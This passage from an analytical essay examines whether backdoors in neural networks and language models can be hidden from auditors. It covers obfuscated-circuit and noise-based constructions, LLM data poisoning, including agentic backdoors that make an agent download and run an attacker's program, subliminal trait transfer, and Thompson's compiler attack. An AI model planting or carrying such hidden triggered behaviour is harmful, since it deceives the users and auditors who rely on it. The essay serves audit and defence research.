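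The planted vectors' outputs are also far too small for the tampering to be statistically hidden. The chance that an honestly generated matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns has a vector with such a small output is less than one in 10⁷⁰. An auditor with unlimited computing power could search all possible vectors, find the planted one, and be practically certain of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer applies at these settings. They think it plausible that no *efficient* test could detect the tampering, but they have no proof.

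They offer little evidence on that point. They found that each row of a backdoored matrix followed the bell curve, but testing rows one at a time doesn't check for a vector that nearly cancels all of them. They also tried the LLL algorithm on matrices with up to 50 columns. It found the planted vector only when κ was very small, and they expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices. That expectation needs testing, because free lattice software can calculate with as many digits as the problem requires.

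### What this means for a classifier

The team built an embedding network because an ordinary classifier breaks the second constraint. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories must eventually reduce hundreds of numbers to ten. This compression creates additional collisions, which an outsider may be able to find easily, so the proof that only the key's holder can produce close collisions no longer works.

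The problem is worse if the bank sees only "approve" or "refuse", because any two approved applications then have the same output, and nobody needs a key to find such a pair. After Snoogle adds a classifier on top of the embedding, the tampering remains just as hard to detect, and *x* and *x* + *z* will still usually get the same answer. But a fraudster wants to turn a refusal into an approval, and adding *z* to a hopeless application will usually leave it refused.

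Snoogle could profit from the backdoor only if adding *z* turned an application that deserves approval into one the bank should refuse. Snoogle has little control over this, because *z* is a random pattern that changes every entry by one unit. The risk is more realistic for a service that compares embeddings directly and has a first layer that heavily compresses its inputs.

The 2022 backdoors for flipping a classifier's answers can either give the key holder exclusive power or stay hidden, but not both. In 2024, researchers extended the hidden kind to larger networks using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can understand it. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest networks in that work must also contain scrambled circuits, which would look strange to a bank expecting an ordinary classifier. They leave open whether a trainer could secretly gain stronger kinds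 of control than collisions in networks like theirs.

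## Whether the proofs reach the networks in use

The cosine backdoor and the near-null vector both sit in a first layer that the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Few people build classifiers that way. A bank is more likely to receive a network in which training changed every weight, or a downloaded network that was trained a little further.

Since 2024, three teams have tried to extend white-box undetectability to more realistic networks. The obstacle for all three was that a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a collection of honest models, and nobody can mathematically describe the collection that ordinary training produces. One team used scrambled networks as the honest models instead, another used networks with random noise added to their weights, and the third kept ordinary networks but went without a proof of undetectability.

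### Scrambled networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* assumes that honest trainers obfuscate their networks before handing them over. The trainer trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit (a web of AND, OR and NOT gates), scrambles the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. Networks produced this way form the reference distribution. The paper justifies the assumption by citing trade secrets and privacy, since someone with readable weights may work out how a model was built or recover some of its training data. It compares the practice to Microsoft shipping Office as machine code without the source code.

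The scrambling has to be indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no feasible test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

At first sight this doesn't help Snoogle, because a backdoored circuit and an honest one behave differently on inputs that contain the trigger. The proof gets around the difficulty with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 256. The argument then compares three circuits:

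- The *honest* circuit is just the classifier.
- The *backdoored* circuit is the classifier with a lock attached. The lock contains a fixed string of 256 bits, and it opens only if the input contains a seed that the generator stretches into that string. Snoogle chose the seed first, so it has the key.
- The *dud* circuit has the same lock, but its string consists of 256 truly random bits.

There are 2¹²⁸ seeds and 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the probability that any seed opens the dud's lock is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If none does, the dud behaves exactly like the honest circuit, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The dud differs from the backdoored circuit only in that its string was chosen at random instead of produced by the generator, and no feasible test can detect that difference either. An auditor who could distinguish the honest circuit from the backdoored one would therefore have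 to be able to distinguish the dud from at least one of them.

The researchers explain that the lock can't simply be a hard logic puzzle that Snoogle knows how to solve. Such puzzles are believed to be hard only in the sense that no single method solves all of them. For any particular puzzle, some trivial program has the answer written into it and would be a successful detector. The generator avoids this problem because its outputs are hard to recognise on average, for a randomly chosen seed.

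The lock also requires a valid digital signature on the rest of the application. A customer who buys an altered application can read the seed from it but can't sign another one. The construction therefore resists white-box inspection and stops customers from making their own triggers, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left open. It works after any training procedure, it needs only tiny changes to the input, and the auditor's advantage is negligible in the cryptographic sense. The theorem holds if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, so the remaining doubts are about the honest networks.

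### The price of obfuscation

Nobody has built one of these networks, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation far from practical. Even converting a network into a circuit would take a lot of work. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, performs about 1.8 billion multiplications to classify one photograph. Each multiplication takes roughly a thousand gates, and a circuit can't reuse its gates, so the circuit would have trillions of them before obfuscation. The researchers leave open whether cruder scrambling or weaker cryptography would be enough.

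Even if obfuscation took little computation, Bogdanov and colleagues' objection that the honest networks also contain obfuscated circuits would still stand. The bank couldn't tell whether its network had a backdoor, but it could tell that the supplier had made this impossible to check, and it could send the network back. The definition of obfuscation covers only circuits of equal size, so honest suppliers would also have to pad their circuits with idle gates to match the size of backdoored ones.

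Obfuscation is meant to ensure that someone with the weights can learn roughly as much as someone who can only run the model. A supplier who obfuscates therefore withholds most of the white-box access it appears to grant. The theorem is a good reason for the bank to prohibit obfuscation in its contract, but a much weaker reason to think that inspection fails when the supplier complies. The researchers think it unlikely that every training procedure allows a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the weights, which is why they restricted their result to obfuscated networks.

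### Language models

The same team extended the construction to language models. The delivered model contains two complete models, one well behaved and one malicious, and a lock that determines which of them answers. The secret has to go into the wording of the text, because a sentence has no equivalent of the final digits of a number on a loan form, which nobody looks at. This requires steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. The researchers assume a suitable method exists and give a simple example in which a word spelled normally stands for 0 and the same word with a common typing error stands for 1.

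A 128-bit seed would require a prompt with 128 such words, and the errors in about 64 of them would make any reader suspicious. Subtler methods could encode the seed in the choice between synonyms, but the prompt would still have to be long enough to hold it. This version also leaves out the signatures, because the researchers weren't sure what it should mean for a language-model backdoor to be non-replicable. Without signatures, someone who intercepted one working prompt and knew how the seed was hidden could reuse it. The equal-size rule would also require every honest language model in the comparison to include idle gates equivalent to a second language model.

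In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models, to create a backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no feasible search can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with all the weights. But the construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might still recognise that something has been added.

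As with the signature backdoor, the mechanism may be visible, but nobody can activate it without the key. The model would therefore pass the many language-model audits that look for bad behaviour by trying hostile prompts or reconstructing triggers.

### Noise as a reference

Anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and thousands of people may then build on it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026) describes an attack for this setting, called Sparse Backdoor, that starts from an ordinary pretrained image classifier. Most of the classifier is an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features. One or more final layers then turn the features into a score for each category. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a signal along a secret direction, plus Gaussian noise, to weights in the final layers. The trigger is a faint pattern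 laid over the picture that changes no colour value by more than 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. It shifts the features along the secret direction, and the altered weights turn this shift into a high score for the attacker's chosen category.

The noise is needed only for the proof, where it supplies the missing reference distribution, which is the same pretrained weights with noise but no signal. An auditor who subtracts the pretrained weights from the delivered ones gets either pure noise or noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks also relied on. If that problem is hard, the advantage of every feasible test tends to zero as the layers get wider, even when the auditor has the original weights for comparison.

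A bank has little interest in telling one noisy network from another, so the team adds an argument for why the result matters. They say that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noise-only model classifies inputs the same way as the clean original, so it is also clean, and any sound detector must judge it clean. But no feasible detector can treat the backdoored model noticeably differently from the noise-only one, so a sound, feasible detector will judge the backdoored model clean too.

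The claim that noise leaves the classifications unchanged depends on each input's margin, the gap between its highest score and the second highest. If the noise moves every score by less than half the margin, the same category still has the highest score. The team assumes that nearly all inputs have a margin of at least some fixed γ and that the noise moves scores by less than γ/2.

This works for ordinary pictures, but the condition doesn't cover pictures with a trigger on them, which are the ones that matter for backdoors. The team's own triggers fooled the noise-only models about as often as they fooled the original models (29.0% against 28.6% in the case where the triggers worked best). Random noise is unlikely to create a backdoor, so the conclusion is probably right even though the condition doesn't quite establish it.

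### Whether a buyer has to accept noisy weights

In the same month, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, from a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, criticised this choice of reference as a strong assumption, because training does not naturally produce pretrained weights with added noise. The paper also objects that the proof assumes ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother alternatives. The second objection matters little for two of the three networks that the Sparse Backdoor team tested, because they have only a single final layer and the signal never passes through a ReLU.

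The Sparse Backdoor paper anticipates the first complaint. It argues that the origin of the noise-only models doesn't matter, because an impossibility proof needs only a counterexample, and a detector that flags a clean model as backdoored is wrong however unusual the model is.

That is correct if a detector has to be right about every possible model, but a bank only needs one that is right about the models suppliers send it. If honest suppliers never add noise to finished weights, the bank can reject any network that contains such noise. This rule will reject some harmless noise-only networks, but no honest supplier will submit one. The rule also suits a regulator who cares more about a network's history than its behaviour, because someone tampered with a noise-only network even if the tampering had no effect.

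The rule would burden honest suppliers, because many people round a network's weights to save memory, and some methods of protecting privacy add noise during training. A bank could tell suppliers in advance which of these changes it allows. Recognising the noise is a harder problem, because trained weights usually keep some of the randomness they started with, and a buyer who lacks the original network can't subtract it. In the smallest of the tested networks, on two of the three sets of pictures, the attack alters the last-layer weights for only five of the ten categories, so an auditor could compare those five with the other five. In the other two networks it alters all ten. The proof shows that noise with a signal looks like noise without one, but it leaves open whether either looks like an ordinary trained network.

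### What the experiments found

The team tried the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used three sets of small pictures: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each figure in the table is a percentage averaged over ten runs.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger works on original | Trigger works on backdoored |
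|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| | ViT | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| | ViT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
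| | ViT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

On CIFAR-10 the trigger works almost every time. On the traffic signs it works less reliably, and the results vary from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. An attacker could try several secret directions and keep the best one.

The team also ran three detectors that try to reconstruct triggers (Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN), each on 90 backdoored models and 90 noise-only ones. The team reports an average distinguishing advantage of 0.12, which it describes as close to guessing.

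| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noise-only models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did not usefully distinguish backdoored models from noise-only ones. Their reported advantages of 0.14 and 0.01 average the size of the gap in each setting regardless of its direction, so chance alone makes them positive. UNICORN seems to have detected some backdoors. It flagged nine of ten backdoored ResNet-18 models on the house numbers, against four of ten noise-only ones, but it missed most of the backdoored models overall.

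### The accuracy gives the backdoor away

The team summarises the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their figures range from 0.2 points, for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, to 9.1 points, for ResNet-18 on the house-number dataset.

These losses don't contradict the margin condition, which concerns only the noise. The planted signal causes nearly all of the loss, since the noise-only models lost at most 0.24 points. The condition fits the two larger networks well. It fits the ConvNet less well, since between 1.2 and 2.8% of its answers changed, although its accuracy hardly moved because some of the changes corrected errors.

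The proof allows the auditor to know what kind of pictures the network should classify, so the auditor can run a held-out test, which is the first check a bank would think of. On the house-number pictures, noise-only ResNet-18 models scored 94.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while backdoored ones scored 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2. A test that flags every model below 93% would almost never flag a noise-only model and would probably catch most of the backdoored ones. By the standard of the formal definition, this is a far better detector than any of the three the team tried.

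The bank may not know what score to expect, so if Snoogle delivers a classifier that is 85% accurate, the bank might assume that the task is hard. To check, it would have to commission a second network or look up what others have achieved on similar data. The vision transformers are a more serious threat because they lost at most 1.4 points.

### The tested signal is too strong for the proof

If sparse PCA is hard, a simple accuracy test shouldn't succeed. It can succeed because the tested attacks don't meet the conditions of the theorem. The hardness assumption holds only when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Let θ be the variance that the signal adds along the secret direction, divided by the variance of the noise. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than

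k × √(ln d / t),

where d is the number of features, k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction and t is the number of weight columns that the attack alters. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the limit is about 17. The team reports that θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k in its ResNet-18 experiments, which puts it at 9,200 or more. That exceeds the limit by a factor of over 500.

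At this strength, an auditor who has the original weights and knows the noise level can detect the signal without solving a hard problem. They can subtract the original weights, square the differences and add them up. In units of the noise variance, a noise-only model gives a total of about 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100. The signal adds 92,000 or more on average, so the test would practically never be wrong.

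The team argues that its settings are compatible with the theorem because the ratio of θ to k does not increase systematically from one network to another. But the theorem assumes that θ becomes small relative to the limit as networks grow, and results from three unrelated architectures can't show that. The attacker would have to make the signal about 23 times weaker to bring ResNet-18 down to the limit without changing the noise, and the experiments don't show whether the trigger would still work.

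The secret direction raises a similar problem. The proof requires it to be random and unknown, but in the experiments the team derived it from the encoder's response to an optimised trigger, because this made the attack more effective. The auditor has the same encoder and could run the same kind of optimisation. The team replies that different random starts lead to different directions, but how much they differ has to be measured and doesn't follow from the hardness of sparse PCA.

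The proof covers weak signals, but the experiment used strong ones. A buyer without the original weights might still fail to find a strong signal, because a trained network has many strong directions of its own. In that case, those directions would hide the backdoor, and the theorem would not explain why the buyer missed it.

### Directions that the network already has

The Norwegian group bases its own attack on those peculiarities. A network that distinguishes deer from horses must contain a direction in the space of its internal activations that leads from one to the other. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes how an attacker can find such a direction in a finished network, strengthen it in the output layer, and then search for a change to the picture that moves the activations along it. The attack requires neither noise nor a change to the architecture. The group concludes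 that every trained network contains backdoor channels and that an attacker need only find and amplify one.

The group treats the audit as a hypothesis test. Given a single set of weights, the auditor must decide whether it came from the unknown distribution of honestly trained networks or from the same distribution with one direction strengthened. The group conjectures, but does not prove, that for some settings no practical test can do this with a useful rate of success, even if the auditor knows how strong the change would be and roughly which direction to examine.

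They reason that trained weights have many strong directions, meaning directions with unusually large variation. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from random matrix theory, gives the variation to expect along each direction if the weights were pure noise. Trained weights exceed the law's limits even when nobody has planted a channel, because the network has learned something. An auditor who finds an unusually strong direction therefore can't tell whether it is a planted channel or part of how the network recognises, for example, horses.

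The conjecture is much weaker than the 2022 definition. It refers to practical tests and useful success without defining either. The group can't yet say how strong the change can be before it becomes detectable. They also assume that the auditor lacks the computers, expertise or data to train clean networks for comparison, whereas the usual definition lets an auditor run the honest training procedure as many times as is computationally feasible. The conjecture therefore wouldn't cover a bank that could afford to train a few honest networks of the same design. Neither the Norwegian group nor the Sparse Backdoor team tested a weight-analysis detector of the kind used in the TrojAI programme.

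The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). In each case the attacker tried to make the classifier mistake one particular category for another, such as one type of white blood cell for another. Across the 16 combinations, the trigger worked on 85 to 100% of images. The group counted Neural Cleanse as successful on a combination if it identified the target category in at least half of the runs, and it met that criterion on none of them.

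The group also applied each trigger to the untampered version of the network. The trigger worked there 53% of the time on average, compared with 93% on the backdoored version. In nine of the 16 combinations, it worked on the untampered network more than half the time. One trigger made an untampered vision transformer classify cars as trucks in 91% of pictures, compared with 95% for the backdoored version. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger never worked on the untampered network but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

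The planted change is therefore sometimes decisive and sometimes barely needed. The comparison may even overstate the backdoor's effect, because the group optimised each trigger for the tampered network. Someone who attacked the honest network directly could probably do better than 53%. If a persistent attacker could exploit the direction as it stood, a hospital worried about misclassified cells would gain little from learning that nobody had strengthened it.

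Accuracy is again a weak point. The vision transformers lost at most three percentage points, and some lost none, but ResNet-18 fell from 93% to 84% on one of the tissue tasks and from 94% to 89% on one of the CIFAR-10 tasks. A hospital with another network for comparison would notice such a drop.

### What a convincing proof would need

The Norwegian group believes that a formal proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and finding one is an open problem. They add that a proof might have limited practical use, because existing defences already fail against their attack. That underrates the value of a proof. Attacks that evade today's detectors are common. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that alters the last layer of a facial-recognition network so that a chosen person no longer matches their own photograph. Its inventors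 considered which statistical tests might expose the change and showed how to evade them. An auditor can always respond with a new test, and only a proof would show that looking for one is pointless.

A proof may not need a full description of trained weights, however. The proof for the cosine backdoor doesn't use one. It relies on the fact that if nobody can feasibly tell two sets of random numbers apart, nobody can feasibly tell apart the networks that the same training procedure makes from them. This holds for any feasible training procedure, including ordinary training, which adjusts every layer. So if Snoogle tampers only with the starting weights, in a way that nobody can feasibly detect, and then trains honestly, the finished network is just as hard to tell from one made without tampering.

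The difficulty is keeping the backdoor working through training. In the cosine classifier the tampered weights don't change, so the key is certain to work. Ordinary training changes them, perhaps millions of times, and may break the precise relation between the weights and the key. A proof along these lines would have to show that the relation survives, for the training methods and network sizes that people use. An attacker who tampers after training can test that the key works, but hiding the change requires a comparison with honest weights that nobody can describe.

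A proof of either kind should also hold at the settings where the attack succeeds. For a classifier, this means stating how strong the signal must be for the trigger to work and how weak it must be to stay hidden, and showing that a signal can meet both limits. Researchers could test this by giving an auditor the original weights and the exact noise level, since a backdoor with a proof based on sparse PCA is supposed to stay hidden even from someone who has both. The Sparse Backdoor results on ResNet-18 would fail this test, because the auditor could detect the backdoor by adding up squares.

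## What published data and source code leave unchecked

Snoogle could plant a backdoor without using cryptography. Suppose it gives the bank the classifier's weights, the complete training set and all its source code. Even if the bank reads every application in the training set and every line of code, it may not discover what the classifier learned from the data, and the program that trained the classifier may differ from the one the bank reads.

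### Poisoned examples with correct labels

An auditor can often find poisoned examples if their labels are wrong, as when an application that should be refused is labelled "approve". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 such examples among 50,000 images. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the 50,000 by how implausible their labels were. The 300 images with the least plausible labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would usually include one or none.

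An attacker can avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong in the target category. On its own this doesn't work well, because a network that can recognise a bird by its shape doesn't need to learn the trigger. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the trigger succeeded more than half the time for only one category. Turner and colleagues made the backdoor work by making the poisoned images slightly harder to recognise, so that the network came to rely on the trigger, though a person would still call the images birds.

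In the bank's case, the poisoned records would be applications that a loan officer would only just approve, each with the trigger added. An auditor who checked every label would find no mistakes. *HalluProbe* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that handle both images and text, notes that correctly labelled poison generally produces weaker backdoors, but cleaning methods based on suspicious labels are less effective against it. The auditor would have to use methods such as spectral signatures, which examine what the network learned from each example.

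Knowing where the records came from helps more than studying them. If the bank supplied the data, it can compare Snoogle's file with its own copy in seconds and find any altered record. If Snoogle bought the data elsewhere, the bank would need the supplier's originals, which may already be poisoned.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Few auditors can read a whole training set. If Snoogle builds its classifier on a language model, the training data include a large part of the public web. A model with 13 billion weights might learn from 260 billion tokens, which would take one person about 1,500 years to read without a break.

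Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of such a collection, often 0.1%, or 260 million poisoned tokens out of 260 billion. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

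The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' text, and regarded a rise of 50 as a clear sign of degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

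The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the team resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it a little further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

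These results make it hard to rely on filters. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that removed 60% of them would have stopped it. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the filter would have needed to remove 96%, and planting more text takes little effort.

But the study has important limits. A filter can easily recognise a page of random tokens, and producing gibberish is much simpler than favouring particular loan applicants. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In their German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

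### Getting the poison in, and keeping it there

An outsider who wants to poison a web collection has to get text past the people who assemble it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted as comments on other people's web pages would get through. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the collection, which is feasible with automated posting.

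Graf and colleagues also studied the effect of having another model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed gibberish and similar attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The poison in the 250-document study would therefore be among the easiest kinds to remove, and slanted sentences that look ordinary are much harder.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether planted behaviour survives further training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. Most of the successful poison was ordinary prose, such as changelogs and forum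 answers, that stated the rule for this behaviour as if it were a fact about computer systems.

When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned and the trigger was one that occurs naturally in some users' folder names, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%. The agents almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they performed as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so it is evidence of little more than an effect above zero.

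So the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour. A few hundred can teach a model to produce gibberish, but ten times as many had only a faint effect on an agent's actions. The effect of model size is also unclear. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models. When Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies, about 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning in models with 65 million weights, but under 15% survived in models with 709 million or more. The two teams planted different things and measured them differently, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen in models hundreds of times larger.

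### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In each of these attacks, someone who found a poisoned document and knew the trigger could see what was wrong with the document. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the training examples don't appear to contain anything relevant.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer containing something other than numbers. A "student" model is trained on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats far more often than before.

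Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case where both models start from the same weights. Call these weights θ₀, and suppose the teacher's trait came from a small change Δ, so its weights are θ₀ + Δ. For any input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights move by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of this movement with Δ is the same multiple of

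⟨*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, Δ⟩ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever *x* is about. The inputs can be lists of numbers even if Δ concerns cats. The argument needs the shared starting point, because a student with different weights would have a different *J*. It also covers only a small step and leaves open how much of the trait the student acquires.

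Early experiments were consistent with this condition, since the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still argued in August 2026 that a shared starting point is required. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that the effect can occur without one. They trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every student in a control group.

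| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical (median) rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability of naming the animal. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights. A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, but some of the effect remains without a shared start. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed very long training that also damaged the students' language, so they may exaggerate what would happen in normal use.

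### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues doubted that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. Most experiments had used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition is its rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the standard instructions from its training, but in only 13% without them.

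Lawrence Feng replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) that the earlier work had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When he adjusted the rate for each rank and supplied enough data, the effect appeared at every rank and with full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning needed up to a million examples instead of 10,000. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights. LoRA is therefore not the cause, but the sensitivity to instructions remains an obstacle for an attacker who can't control how others use the model.

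There are several competing explanations for how the trait transfers. Camila Blank and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), propose that the student learns a direction in its internal activations that produces the trait. They could not induce a preference for some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by adding such a direction, and those preferences did not transfer through the numbers either. Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies could carry much of the signal. When they drew numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which destroyed every other pattern, the lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in another family, OLMo. Where frequencies carry the signal, an auditor with clean lists from the same model could notice a difference but could not tell what it meant.

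Subliminal learning can transfer harmless traits, such as a fondness for cats, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it can also transfer a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks. The paper presents this as proof that such transfer can happen, and says the transfer is sensitive to the exact setup.

### Filters that know what to look for

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on more ordinary data, using 52,000 everyday questions and requests instead of number lists. The team told the teacher model to answer briefly and to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target, which left a dataset that seemed designed to teach brevity. Students from model families other than the teacher's still picked up the preference.

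The team then tried to clean the data with 11 defences, including spectral signatures. Some of these used information that no real auditor would have. One filter was a language model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, and it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. Having another model rewrite every answer worked better but didn't stop the attack. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite fell from 80% to 60%, and for Stalin from 33% to 8%. One classifier, trained on labelled poisoned examples for the same targets, stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

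In these tests every example was poisoned, so removing a few per cent could hardly have helped. Unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider posting comments on web pages couldn't reach such proportions, but a company that sells a whole dataset could. Draganov and colleagues also used a half-poisoned dataset to make a version that showed a preference for Catholicism when the question hinted at Reagan. Asking the models directly about their preferences exposed the version without a trigger in every test, but it also cast suspicion on 30% of clean models and worked much less well on the version with a trigger.

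*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) proposes a defence that examines how the data change the student instead of the data themselves. It assumes that a teacher leaves the same trait in everything it generates. If a developer trains on several datasets from that teacher and averages the resulting weight changes, the parts specific to each task should cancel and the trait should stand out as the most consistent part. A supplier who put the trait into only one of the datasets would break this assumption.

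The bank is at risk if Snoogle adds invented applications to the training set or has an existing model score the real ones. The records could all look reasonable. It would help the bank to have the model that generated them and the instructions that model received. An instruction to favour Reagan is obvious to anyone who reads it. But if the trait is in the generating model's weights, the bank has to audit that model too, and faces the same problem it had with the classifier.

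### Source code and the program that runs

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that computers run, and Thompson described one that inserts a backdoor as it translates.

Thompson changed a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret way in. Anybody who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but the change was still visible in the compiler's source. People use an existing compiler to translate the source of the next version, so Thompson added a second change that recognised the compiler's source and inserted both changes into the new compiler. He translated this version once, then deleted the changes from the source. The source of both programs was then clean,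 but every compiler built with the tampered one contained both changes.

Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from code they didn't write, and that tampering gets harder to find at lower levels, such as inside a processor. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a page of links about his lecture, mentions infections that later spread through two development tools, Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

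David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. An auditor who has the suspect compiler and its published source does the following:

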